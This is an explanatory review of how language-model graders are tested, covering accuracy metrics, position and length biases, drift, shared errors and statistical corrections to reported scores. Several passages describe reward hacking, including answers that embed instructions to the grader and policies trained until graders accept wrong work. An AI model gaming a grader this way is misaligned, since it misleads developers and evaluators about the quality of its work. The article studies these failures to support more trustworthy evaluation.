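# Testing the Graders: How Accurate and How Resistant to Gaming Are Language Models That Judge Other Models' Work?

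## How language models grade work, and how the graders are tested

A grader is a language model that scores, ranks or reviews the output of another system, usually another language model. Papers also call it a "verifier" or an "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM is short for large language model). Developers rely on graders where no program can check the work, as with summaries, medical answers and long coding sessions, which have many acceptable forms. People who could judge such work well are slow and expensive. Since 2023, a research literature has developed on how far to trust graders' judgments.

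*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a single grading call, condensed from a real case. A user debugging a deployment asks a coding assistant to open a file of secrets and paste in a key. The assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal such secrets and never to mention this rule to the user. It refuses, and explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The grader receives the whole exchange and must decide whether it meets one criterion, that the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The grader answers yes, on the grounds that the assistant refused to reveal secrets. Human annotators marked the criterion as unmet. The assistant was right to refuse, but it disclosed the rule when it explained why.

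The grader's reason is true but applies to a different criterion, whether the key stayed secret. Someone who read only the verdict and the reason would have little cause to object.

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) defines a grader as one model combined with one prompt, so changing either produces a different grader. The prompt contains the task, the answer, the standard to apply and a format for the reply. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), the prompt tells the model to consider one criterion and ignore the rest of the answer. The model must also count a partly met criterion as failed, treat "at least" and "exactly" as different requirements, and reply with a 1 or a 0 and a short reason.

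Zheng, Chiang and colleagues introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge" in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). They had GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compare six chatbots' answers to the 80 two-turn questions in a new benchmark, MT-Bench. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. GPT-4's agreement with the experts ranged from 70% when two chatbots were similar in quality to nearly 100% when they were far apart. Others had already tried using language models as graders, but this was the first systematic study of the method, which was widely adopted afterward.

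### Forms of grading

In pairwise comparison, the grader reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *SoK* (2026), a survey of legal grading, reports that a GPT-5.4 grader matched attorneys' rankings of answers more closely when it compared pairs than when it applied a rubric. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, and RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* notes that some open-ended work has no second answer to compare. A preference alone also doesn't show a student or developer what went wrong. The order of the two answers can affect the verdict, so Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison twice with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the same answer won both times.

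The grader can instead score a single answer, as in MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) lists the uses that need an absolute judgement, including educational feedback and reward in training. However, the scale has no fixed reference point. Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores would probably shift more than pairwise results if the grading model changed.

A rubric breaks the overall score into a written list of weighted requirements, called criteria. In the simplest version, the grader judges each criterion met or unmet. *RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a function that takes an instruction, an answer and one criterion, and returns 1 or 0. Its example criteria vary widely in difficulty, and include whether a list runs from oldest to newest, whether every sentence uses the future tense, and whether the answer fits the persona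 of a painfully shy eleven-year-old. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also allows criteria with ordered levels or unordered categories, and a verdict of "cannot assess" when the answer gives too little information. Its software makes a separate call for each criterion, so that a good impression on one does not affect the verdict on another, and it requires a reason for each verdict.

Rao and Callison-Burch combine the verdicts by adding up the weights of the criteria that apply, including negative weights for faults, and dividing by the total of the positive weights. They then limit the result to between 0 and 1. An answer that meets criteria worth 3 and 1, misses one worth 2, and commits a fault weighted −2 scores (3 + 1 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. If the grader overlooks the fault, the score doubles to 0.67.

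Reference-based grading puts a correct answer in the prompt. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation of a service that the company is withdrawing, awards 1 for an exact match with the reference answer, 0.5 for a somewhat similar meaning and 0 otherwise. A reference can make grading much more accurate. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 on ten mathematics questions, with the answers shown in both orders, and found that it passed an incorrect answer in 14 of 20 trials. When they first had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then showed it that solution as a reference, the failures fell to 3. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small graders gave exams the same scores as expensive ones when they worked from a rubric built on the official answer. Without the rubric, scores rose and differed more between graders. Much of the hard evidence about graders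 therefore concerns reference-free grading, where there is no known correct answer to compare against.

The least structured form of grading is a written review, in which the grader lists the faults in a paper, program or proof and often adds a score. Nobody sets the criteria beforehand, so each fault it lists is a claim that may be false, and a correct verdict can rest on a fault that does not exist. Some developers add a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the cited faults exist and justify the score. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) surveys such "judges of judges".

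### Uses of the verdicts

Most model graders work alongside other checks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent handling a customer's refund request. A program checks the database to confirm that the refund went through, and a model grader judges whether the agent showed empathy and explained the outcome clearly. Program checks are fast and repeatable, but they can reject valid answers that take an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard of quality, but they are slow and expensive. Model graders can handle free-form work at scale, but their verdicts can vary from run to run, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human judgments.

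Benchmarks turn graders' verdicts into a score for each system. Developers also use the verdicts to filter data, monitor agents as they work, pick the best of many outputs and supply the reward in training. In peer review, a grader's list of faults can supplement or replace a human referee's report.

The same grading error does more harm in some of these uses than in others. In a benchmark, it misstates how good a system is but doesn't change the system. In selection, wrong answers can make up a large share of those accepted. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly one time in ten, and the grader accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 9 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so half the accepted answers are wrong even though the grader judged 90 of the 100 correctly. Training does change the system. It makes whatever those 9 wrong answers have in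 common more frequent, so the 10% error rate measured beforehand is no longer reliable.

In reinforcement learning from a grader's score, the policy (the model in training) writes an answer, the grader scores it, and an update to the policy makes high-scoring answers more likely. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to DeepSeekMath, a project of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's "advantage" is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update then raises the probability of answers above the average and lowers that of answers below it, as *COPO* (2025) explains. If every answer gets the same score, all the advantages are zero and, as *RePO* (2025) notes, the prompt contributes little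 to learning. This makes a false acceptance harmful on hard prompts, where every answer in a group may be wrong. If the grader rejects all of four wrong answers, none gains on the others. If it accepts one, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the accepted answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, the same as the only right answer in a group of four would get.

### Measuring a grader's accuracy

Testing the grader itself, or meta-evaluation, means comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which are verdicts from a more trustworthy source such as experts or tests. Peng and colleagues asked hired annotators and a separate internal group to label 2,458 pairs of outputs and criteria independently. The two groups agreed on only 90.4% of the pairs, and the researchers settled the disagreements by going back to the evidence. This took about 500 hours of skilled labour. Stronger models can supply labels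 more cheaply. Pan and colleagues kept the labels on which a panel of models agreed, compared 160 of them with human verdicts, and found 85% agreement, so a grader tested against labels of that quality will sometimes be marked wrong for a correct verdict.

For yes-or-no verdicts, four measures recur:

- The true-positive rate is the share of correct work that the grader accepts.
- The false-positive rate is the share of wrong work that it accepts.
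- Balanced accuracy is the average of the true-positive rate and the share of wrong work that the grader rejects. A perfect grader gets 1, and one that guesses, or always returns the same verdict, gets 0.5.
- Cohen's kappa is agreement beyond chance: observed agreement minus chance agreement, divided by 1 minus chance agreement. Chance agreement is what two raters would reach if each kept their own proportions of yes and no but handed them out at random. Kappa is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement.

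Suppose experts mark 90 of 100 criteria as met. Grader A marks all 100 as met. Grader B misjudges 9 of the 90 met criteria and 1 of the 10 unmet ones.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
| Met criteria accepted | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Unmet criteria accepted | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Agreement with experts | 90% | 90% |
| True-positive rate | 1 | 0.9 |
| False-positive rate | 1 | 0.1 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.5 | 0.9 |
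| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.59 |

Grader A found none of the ten faults, yet its plain agreement with the experts is the same as that of a grader that found nine. Grader A's kappa is 0 because it always marks "met" and the experts mark "met" 90% of the time, so chance alone would give 90% agreement.

Labels are usually lopsided, which makes accuracy misleading in practice. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two graders that screened 1,000 responses for safety violations, which 8.3% of the responses contained. One grader caught 76% of the violations and judged 85% of all responses correctly. The other caught 57% and judged 90% correctly. The first grader therefore had lower accuracy but higher balanced accuracy, at 0.81 compared with 0.75.

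Kappa is flawed because it also changes with the mix of labels. Grader B's kappa is 0.59, but the same error rates on evenly split labels would give 0.8. Collot and colleagues add that correcting for chance is irrelevant when the labels are the truth. That is a good argument for balanced accuracy when the labels are reliable. Kappa is still useful for comparing two fallible raters, such as the two groups of annotators.

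Percentages from different studies also need to be compared carefully. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 graders and reports that 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance explains only part of the gap. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. The agreement figure also excludes comparisons that people called ties, while kappa appears to include them.

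### Four ways of failing

The simplest failure is random error, where the same grader gives different verdicts on the same work with the same prompt. Researchers can detect it by repeating the call and reduce it by averaging over many calls or items.

Systematic bias shifts verdicts in the same direction every time, so repeating the grading neither reveals nor reduces it. Two of the graders that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, repeated their own verdicts with a reliability above 0.95. Yet when each pair of answers was shown in both orders, the share of wins for the answer shown first was 19 and 12.5 percentage points away from 50%, respectively. Some biases fade as models change. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers with a reworded copy of their own lists, and two of three graders preferred the padded version 91% of the time. In 2026 Norman and colleagues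 found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 graders, though they used only one prompt. In training with GRPO, leniency that adds the same amount to every score cancels out, because the method uses only score differences within a group. But a bias towards a feature that answers can acquire, such as length, becomes part of what the policy learns.

Drift is a change over time in the scores the same work receives, caused by a change in the grading model, the rule or how the rule is read. Changing the grading model can have a large effect. When Pan and colleagues had three models check the same set of answers against whole lists of criteria in a single pass, the answers scored 55% under GPT-5.1 and 80% under GPT-4o. Adjusting scores by a constant can't always correct for the change. *MeditronFO* (2026), a project on clinical language models, used Gemma-4-31B to grade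 HealthBench, a health benchmark whose original grader is GPT-4.1. Gemma was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria specific to one conversation and stricter on general ones, so the project compares models only under the same grader and doesn't compare its scores with published results.

Gaming, or reward hacking, raises the grader's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. OpenAI describes the symptom as high marks from the model grader but poor marks from human experts. The crudest method is to put an instruction to the grader inside the answer. *SoK* reports that such attacks succeed 56.9% of the time on average against rubric-based graders. Optimisation can also produce subtler methods that nobody planned, and several have appeared in training experiments. High balanced accuracy on a fixed test set does not rule out gaming, because the answers usually come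 from systems that were not trained against that grader. Researchers detect gaming with a held-out check, a test of correctness or quality that neither the grader nor the model being trained sees, and repeat it as optimisation continues.

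## Comparisons with expert judgement

Most tests of graders collect outputs from several systems and count how often the grader's verdicts match the reference labels. The score depends on the grader, but also on who supplied the labels and which outputs the researchers kept. Both choices visibly affect the scores in RubricEval, Pan and colleagues' benchmark of single-criterion verdicts.

### RubricEval's labels and scores

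Pan and colleagues began with 20,685 criteria from six existing benchmarks, all written or checked by people. For each instruction they picked one of nine open-weight models at random and used its response unaltered, so every failure in the benchmark is one a model actually produced. Labelling everything by hand would have taken too long, so they gave most of the work to other graders.

A panel of four models (DeepSeek V3.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) first checked each response against its whole list of criteria in a single pass. The researchers discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The panel then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, giving reasons. The 2,034 cases on which the panel was now unanimous became the easy split. The others went to two arbiters, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which read the panel's reasons before giving their verdicts.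 The 1,452 cases on which the arbiters agreed became the hard split, and the researchers dropped the rest. The two splits contain 3,486 criteria, about a sixth of the original number.

The procedure is based on a trial of 506 cases that two people had labelled. Half were responses on which graders had disagreed, and half were copies that GPT-4.1 had edited to reverse the correct verdict. When the four panel members were unanimous, they matched the human label 96.6% of the time. When they disagreed, a majority vote matched it only 69.5% of the time, and o3 alone matched it 79.9% of the time. Requiring the two arbiters to agree raised agreement with the human label to 85.4%.

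The table gives the balanced accuracy of selected graders, on which guessing scores 50%, and each model's part in making the labels.

| Grader | Easy split | Hard split | Part in the labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not tested | 55.7% | panel |
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% | none |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | not tested | 59.2% | panel |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 63.1% | panel |
| Qwen3-235B | 89.9% | 63.9% | none |
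| GPT-5.1 | not tested | 72.3% | none |
| DeepSeek-R1 | not tested | 73.6% | arbiter |
| gpt-oss-120b | 89.6% | 75.9% | none |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 83.0% | none |
| o3 | not tested | 84.8% | arbiter |

GPT-4o, a common grader in instruction-following benchmarks, does little better than guessing on the hard split. But the way Pan and colleagues chose the hard cases lowers some models' scores. Every hard case split a panel of four models, so at least one member was wrong about it. If the members gave the same verdicts again when tested, their average score could not exceed 75%, however good they were on ordinary criteria. The three members that appear in the results did worse than every other model tested except GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one of them, so its last place is weak evidence that it is a poor grader.

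The selection favours o3, however, because a case entered the hard split only if o3 endorsed its label. DeepSeek-R1 had the same advantage and scored only 73.6%, so being an arbiter does not guarantee a high score. Gemini 3 Pro's 83.0% is better evidence of what a strong grader can do, since that model had no part in the labelling. It also scores slightly higher than o3 on macro-F1, the benchmark's other measure of accuracy (79.5% to 79.1%).

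The labels also make high scores hard to interpret. People agreed with 85% of the labels in the 160-case check, with a sampling error of five or six percentage points. A grader that always gave the human verdict would therefore score about 85%, roughly the same as o3. The benchmark is good enough to show that GPT-4o does badly on disputed criteria, but not to rank the top-scoring graders.

The instructions also affect how well a model grades. On a mixture of easy and hard cases, GPT-4.1 scored 63.4% when it checked the whole list of criteria at once and gave only verdicts, and 82.2% when it took one criterion at a time and wrote out its reasoning first. In a separate test, the same change reduced the spread between three graders' scores for one model's responses from 25 percentage points to 12.

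### Law, mathematics and medicine

Grading against RubricEval's criteria mostly takes careful reading. In specialist fields the grader also needs the specialist's knowledge, and the labels cost more. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 649 Chinese legal questions with 12,337 criteria, using reference answers and rubrics written by legal experts. To test the grader, Qwen3.6-27B, three legal experts scored six models' answers to 50 of the questions. The grader gave the same verdict as an expert on 79.4% of criteria, with an average kappa of 0.589. The main results do not include how often the experts agreed with one another, so it is hard to say whether a fourth expert would have agreed with them more often than the grader did.

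Chen and colleagues' grader, Qwen3.6-27B, put pairs of models in the same order as the experts 90% of the time, and three other graders agreed with it on about 99% of pairs. The researchers take the second figure as a sign that their findings do not depend on the choice of grader. However, the comparison among graders covered 18 models, including four that scored below 20% and are easy to place last. The experts ranked only six models, whose scores were much closer together.

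In mathematics, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) tested seven graders on more than 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 university-level problems. Forty-eight experts, all with at least some doctoral-level coursework, spent over 1,000 hours scoring the proofs on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. Two experts worked on each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The researchers set the pass mark at 0.9, the score for a valid argument with a small gap in the explanation. A proof with one localized logical error scored 0.75 and failed. The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs.

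| Grader | Proofs passed | Failed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 0.61 |

(The balanced accuracies and the two rounded rejection rates follow by arithmetic from the published figures.)

DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because its wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel. It passes two in five of the proofs that experts failed and fails one in eight of those they passed. Experts failed about one in six of the proofs that GPT-5.2 Pro passed.

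The test may exaggerate the problem somewhat. In analysis, many of the failed proofs scored 0.75, so some of the wrongly accepted proofs only narrowly failed. Gonzalez and colleagues also asked each grader to give its score before its justification, and Pan and colleagues found that graders do worse when they don't write out their reasoning before the verdict.

However, these graders were helped by a rubric for each problem that set out the steps of a valid proof. Their leniency is consistent with earlier work that Gonzalez and colleagues cite. In a 2025 study by Jain and colleagues, graders accepted more than 96% of correct solutions but rejected fewer than 25% of invalid ones. Krumdick and colleagues found that graders fail on problems they could not solve themselves. That would explain why a reference answer helped GPT-4 so much in the small mathematics test by Zheng and colleagues, since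 the grader could compare two answers instead of solving the problem. A reference probably helps less with proofs, because a proof can take a different approach from the reference and still be valid.

In medicine, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared three recent low-cost graders with human labels from HealthBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched the human raters' majority verdict on 79.6% of criteria, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on 76.4% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 70.4%. Unbalanced labels can inflate these raw agreement rates, so they are not comparable with the balanced accuracies for proofs. HealthBench's developers also refined its criteria with a model grader in mind, which may have made them easier for models to apply.

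### Graders beside human raters

If a grader agreed with experts 75% of the time, that would be poor if the experts agreed with each other 95% of the time, and excellent if they agreed only 60% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch compared these two kinds of agreement on six sets of material that several people had rated on ordered scales. They scored each human rater against the average of the other raters, and each grader against the average of all the human raters, rounding both averages to the nearest level. The table shows how often the levels matched exactly.

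| Material | GPT-5.6 Luna | Gemini 3.8 Flash | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Human rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language learners' essays | 14.1% | 29.8% | 15.0% | 51.4% |
| Whole chatbot dialogues | 46.7% | 56.9% | 46.9% | 64.9% |
| Single chatbot turns | 57.7% | 60.6% | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Replies in a set persona | 60.6% | 60.6% | 57.8% | 72.6% |
| Replies based on given facts | 62.5% | 65.6% | 58.8% | 61.7% |
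| Answers to laypeople's questions | 71.6% | 67.4% | 65.0% | 55.4% |

The graders fell furthest behind on the essays, where they were much too strict. The human labels put 36.3% of the ratings in the top two levels, and no language-model grader put more than 4.2% there. Rounding explains a little of this, because nearly half the essay labels fell exactly between two levels and the researchers rounded them up. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written criteria, though they proposed this after seeing the results. The ratings are predictable from the text, since Perplexity's Decider, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no explanation, reached 51.0% on the essays, on par with the human raters.

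The graders' lead on answers to laypeople's questions means less than it seems to. A rule that predicted the rating only from whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was right 68.1% of the time, and none of the graders did significantly better. On another set, of assistants' replies, always guessing the same label matched the labels 60.0% of the time, while the three graders scored between 39.2% and 54.6%. A grader can match or beat human raters without doing the task well, and comparing it with a simple baseline is an easy way to check.

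### How agreement varies with the work

An overall agreement rate also averages over criteria that graders handle very differently. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their grading software, Autorubric, on chemistry exam answers that teaching assistants had marked. Gemini 3 Flash matched the assistants on 78.0% of 819 decisions, and on 80.7% after seeing five marked examples (kappa 0.587). Kappa was 0.83 for a question that asked students to find the mistakes in a flawed answer, and 0.44 for one on ionization energies. The ionization question had separate criteria for a full and a partial explanation of the same point. In another run, the grader agreed with the assistants on the partial-explanation criterion for only 5 of 32 students, mostly because it gave credit that they had withheld. A full explanation arguably contains a partial one, and the assistants may have meant the two criteria as alternatives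 without writing that down.

Newer models have made little difference on this task. In September 2026 the three low-cost graders matched between 76.1% and 79.2% of the assistants' decisions, on a different sample of the same exam answers. A much older and smaller language model trained on the assistants' marks reached 86.8%. The general-purpose graders seem to lack knowledge of how the assistants apply the rubric more than knowledge of chemistry.

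Graders can also be lenient in one part of a subject and strict in another. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct a new object, Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 higher than experts did on a scale from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than experts did. Gonzalez and colleagues attribute this strictness to graders requiring routine steps that experts let an author skip. Lowering all scores to correct for leniency would therefore make the complex analysis scores less accurate.

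The same type of criterion can be easy for one grader and hard for another. On RubricEval criteria about the order of items, GPT-4o was right 61.3% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 94.7%. GPT-4o also did worse than its average at judging whether a response had completed its task. gpt-oss-120b was least accurate at judging whether a response kept to a persona, where even the correct verdict can be unclear.

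Agreement may also fall as the graded work gets better. In another test of Autorubric, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each applied 931 criteria to reports by three "deep research" systems, agents that search the literature and write up what they find. This test had no expert verdicts, so it measures only whether the two graders agree with each other.

| System graded | Plain agreement | Cohen's kappa |
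|---|---|---|
| Grok3 DeepSearch (weakest) | 82.9% | 0.654 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 77.2% | 0.497 |
| Gemini DeepResearch (strongest) | 75.4% | 0.398 |

Kappa fell partly because a strong system meets most criteria, and lopsided verdicts lower kappa even when the rate of agreement stays the same. But the rate of agreement fell too. On the criteria that the benchmark's designers considered most important, kappa for the strongest system was only 0.314. Three systems are too few to establish a rule, though Zheng and colleagues also found that agreement dropped when two chatbots were close in quality.

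The disagreements affected the benchmark's conclusions. In three-quarters of them, Gemini 3 Flash marked a criterion as met and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Both graders ranked the systems in the same order overall, but the gap between the top two was statistically significant only under Claude Sonnet 4.5. The graders ranked all three systems identically on only 15 of 65 questions. Developers comparing two strong systems are therefore relying on graders for the judgements on which they agree least.

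### Errors that graders share

An obvious remedy is to have several graders vote, which works well if they make independent mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch tested whether they do, using the three low-cost graders and Jev, a TypeSafe model that, like the Decider, returns probabilities instead of text. The researchers thought Jev might make different errors because it works so differently.

The graders mostly made the same mistakes as one another. On all seven datasets with ordered scales, they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For assistants' replies, the average weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more heavily, was 0.66 between graders and 0.31 between graders and labels.

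The researchers then took Jev's 12 most confident errors on each set, 84 in all, and looked up what the three language models had answered. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. Some repetition is expected, since graders that are all too strict will often be wrong in the same direction. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often each grader gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and correct label, which predicted a repetition rate of 50.3%. More expensive models from the same three vendors repeated 94.8% of the errors, and the original three repeated 97.2% when set to reason for longer. The study did not include the vendors' flagship models.

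Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the labels. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on material with several raters, 62 were on items where the raters had disagreed. When all four graders give the same answer on such an item, they could be right and the label wrong. But the graders also shared errors on items where the raters had been unanimous, and mislabeling does not explain those.

Rao and Callison-Burch gained almost nothing by taking the median of several graders' verdicts, which did not significantly beat the best single grader in any condition they tried. Sending only the uncertain cases to a second grader saved money but added at most 2.7 percentage points of accuracy with the low-cost graders, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the cut-off for uncertainty.

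Agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that they are right. This weakens the robustness check in the legal benchmark, where other graders reproduced Qwen3.6-27B's ranking more closely than the experts did. It also affects RubricEval's easy split, whose labels are the verdicts on which four graders agreed. In the trial with human labels, unanimous verdicts were wrong only 3.4% of the time, so the effect on the easy split is probably small. But a grader would still gain marks for sharing those errors and lose marks for avoiding them.

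### Noisy labels and optimised outputs

Expert labels can be wrong, and some disagreements between experts have no right answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) includes an answer from a Thai bar exam that one examiner scored at 1 and another at 7. Both noticed that the answer never named Section 1023/1, the decisive provision. The first examiner gave minimal credit for that reason, while the second considered the section implicit in the reasoning. Three language models identified the same omission and gave 5.5, 5.5 and 6. The models' accuracy on this answer depends entirely on which examiner supplies the label, and averaging the two labels would produce a score that neither examiner supports. The examiners agreed about what the answer contained, so they needed a rule on how many marks to deduct for an unnamed provision rather than a more careful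 reading.

Counting matching verdicts also gives full credit to a grader that reaches the right verdict for a wrong reason.

Even with perfect labels, these comparisons leave out work from systems optimised to raise the grader's score. Rao and Callison-Burch describe a small experiment with such a system. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote peer reviews of ten papers, and Gemini 3 Flash graded the reviews against ten criteria. Gemini 3 Flash then rewrote the reviewer's instructions to address the criteria the reviews had failed. One round of this raised the average score from 0.47 to 0.85, slightly above the 0.82 that the reviewer got with instructions written by experts.

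The researchers then generated fresh reviews and had GPT-5.4-mini grade them. The gain from rewriting shrank from 0.38 to 0.16, and the rewritten instructions scored below the experts' version, 0.74 against 0.78. Ten papers are too few to tell whether the rewritten instructions suited Gemini 3 Flash in particular or the two graders use the scale differently. Checking Gemini 3 Flash against experts beforehand could not have settled this either, because the optimisation had not yet produced the reviews in question.

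## Statistical results on scores from imperfect graders

Comparing a grader's verdicts with those of experts gives its true-positive and false-positive rates. If those rates also hold for a new set of answers, algebra converts the grader's pass rate into an estimate of the share of answers that are right.

### Correcting a reported pass rate

The answers that a grader passes are the right ones it accepts plus the wrong ones it fails to catch:

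reported pass rate = true accuracy × true-positive rate + (1 − true accuracy) × false-positive rate

Suppose a grader accepts 95% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, and 60% of a model's answers are right. The right answers contribute 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% and the wrong ones 0.40 × 0.20 = 8%, so the grader reports 65%. Solving for true accuracy gives the correction:

true accuracy = (reported pass rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

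In the example, this is (0.65 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 0.60. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to language-model graders.

The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. It equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. Uncorrected pass rates shrink the differences between models by this factor, so with a J of 0.75 a true improvement of 10 points appears as 7.5. They also overstate the accuracy of weak models and understate that of strong ones. For the grader in the example, the change from overstating to understating happens at an accuracy of 80%.

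DeepSeek-V3's errors partly cancelled out in the test on university-level proofs. They would have cancelled out completely if about 76% of the proofs had been sound. If only 20% had been sound, a grader with the same error rates would have marked 49% of all the proofs as sound.

The correction fails if the error rates change. Suppose developers train the model against this grader, and the model learns to write wrong answers that the grader accepts half the time. True accuracy stays at 60%, but the reported pass rate rises to 0.57 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 77%. Applying the old correction gives (0.77 − 0.20) / 0.75 = 76%, so the corrected score rises by 16 points, more than the uncorrected score does.

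### The cost of estimating the error rates

Even without gaming, the grader's error rates are estimated from a limited number of expert labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for chance variation in the sample of graded answers, the estimated true-positive rate and the estimated false-positive rate. Grading more answers reduces only the first source of variation. The interval's width is also divided by J, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, so all three sources add more uncertainty when the grader is weak.

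An evaluator with a few hundred expert labels could instead ignore the grader and average the labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than this average. A grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be at least 85% accurate, even with unlimited grading. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

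Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, studied the same problem in safety certification, where a developer must show that a model's failure rate is below some limit. Suppose the limit is 25% and the grader is the one from the example, which catches 80% of failures and wrongly fails 5% of good answers. It would flag 23.75% of the answers of a model exactly at the limit. With 10,000 graded answers and exact knowledge of the error rates, a model passes under their formula if the grader flags less than about 23.0% of its answers. If the error rates are estimated from 100 labelled answers, 25 of them failures, the cut-off drops to about 19.2%. A model then needs a true failure rate of about 19% to have an even chance of passing. Using the 100 labels alone, without the grader, would be slightly stricter, requiring a true failure rate of about 18%.

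### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a few expert labels with many automated grades without estimating the two error rates. Suppose a grader passes 77% of 10,000 answers. Experts then label another 200 answers, drawn at random from the same source, and pass 59%, while the grader passes 76% of those 200. The grader was 17 points too generous on the labelled answers, so the estimate is 77 − 17 = 60%. In general:

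estimate = average grade on the large set + average of (expert label − grade) on the labelled set

The estimate is unbiased however bad the grader is, as long as the labelled answers are a random sample of the kind being graded. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give its variance:

variance = variance of the grades / number of graded answers + variance of (grade − label) / number of labelled answers

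With thousands of automated grades, the first term is close to zero. The second is small when grades and labels rise and fall together. With a poor grader, it can exceed the variance of the labels, and then using the grades makes the estimate less precise than using the labels alone. The usual remedy, PPI++, multiplies the grades by a weight chosen to minimise the variance of the estimate. A weight of 0 removes the grades from the estimate, and a weight of 1 gives the formula above.

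When automated grades are plentiful and given the best weight, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times what it would be with the expert labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between grades and labels. The share of labels saved is therefore ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 saves about half. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that, for comparing two systems, the relevant correlation is between the difference in their automated grades and the difference in their expert labels.

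The table applies these results to the running example, with 200 randomly chosen expert labels and unlimited automated grades. It gives the margin of error of a 95% confidence interval, in percentage points.

| Method | False-positive rate 0.20 | False-positive rate 0.50, after gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | ±6.8 | ±6.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the new labels | ±5.6 | ±11.0 |
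| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | ±4.3 | ±5.8 |

(The margins follow by arithmetic from the published variance formulas.)

When answers are gamed, prediction-powered inference saves only 27% of the expert labels, down from 59%. Its estimate remains unbiased because the experts label the gamed answers themselves. The Rogan–Gladen correction also stays accurate on average if the grader's error rates are estimated from fresh labels, but it becomes less precise than using the expert labels alone.

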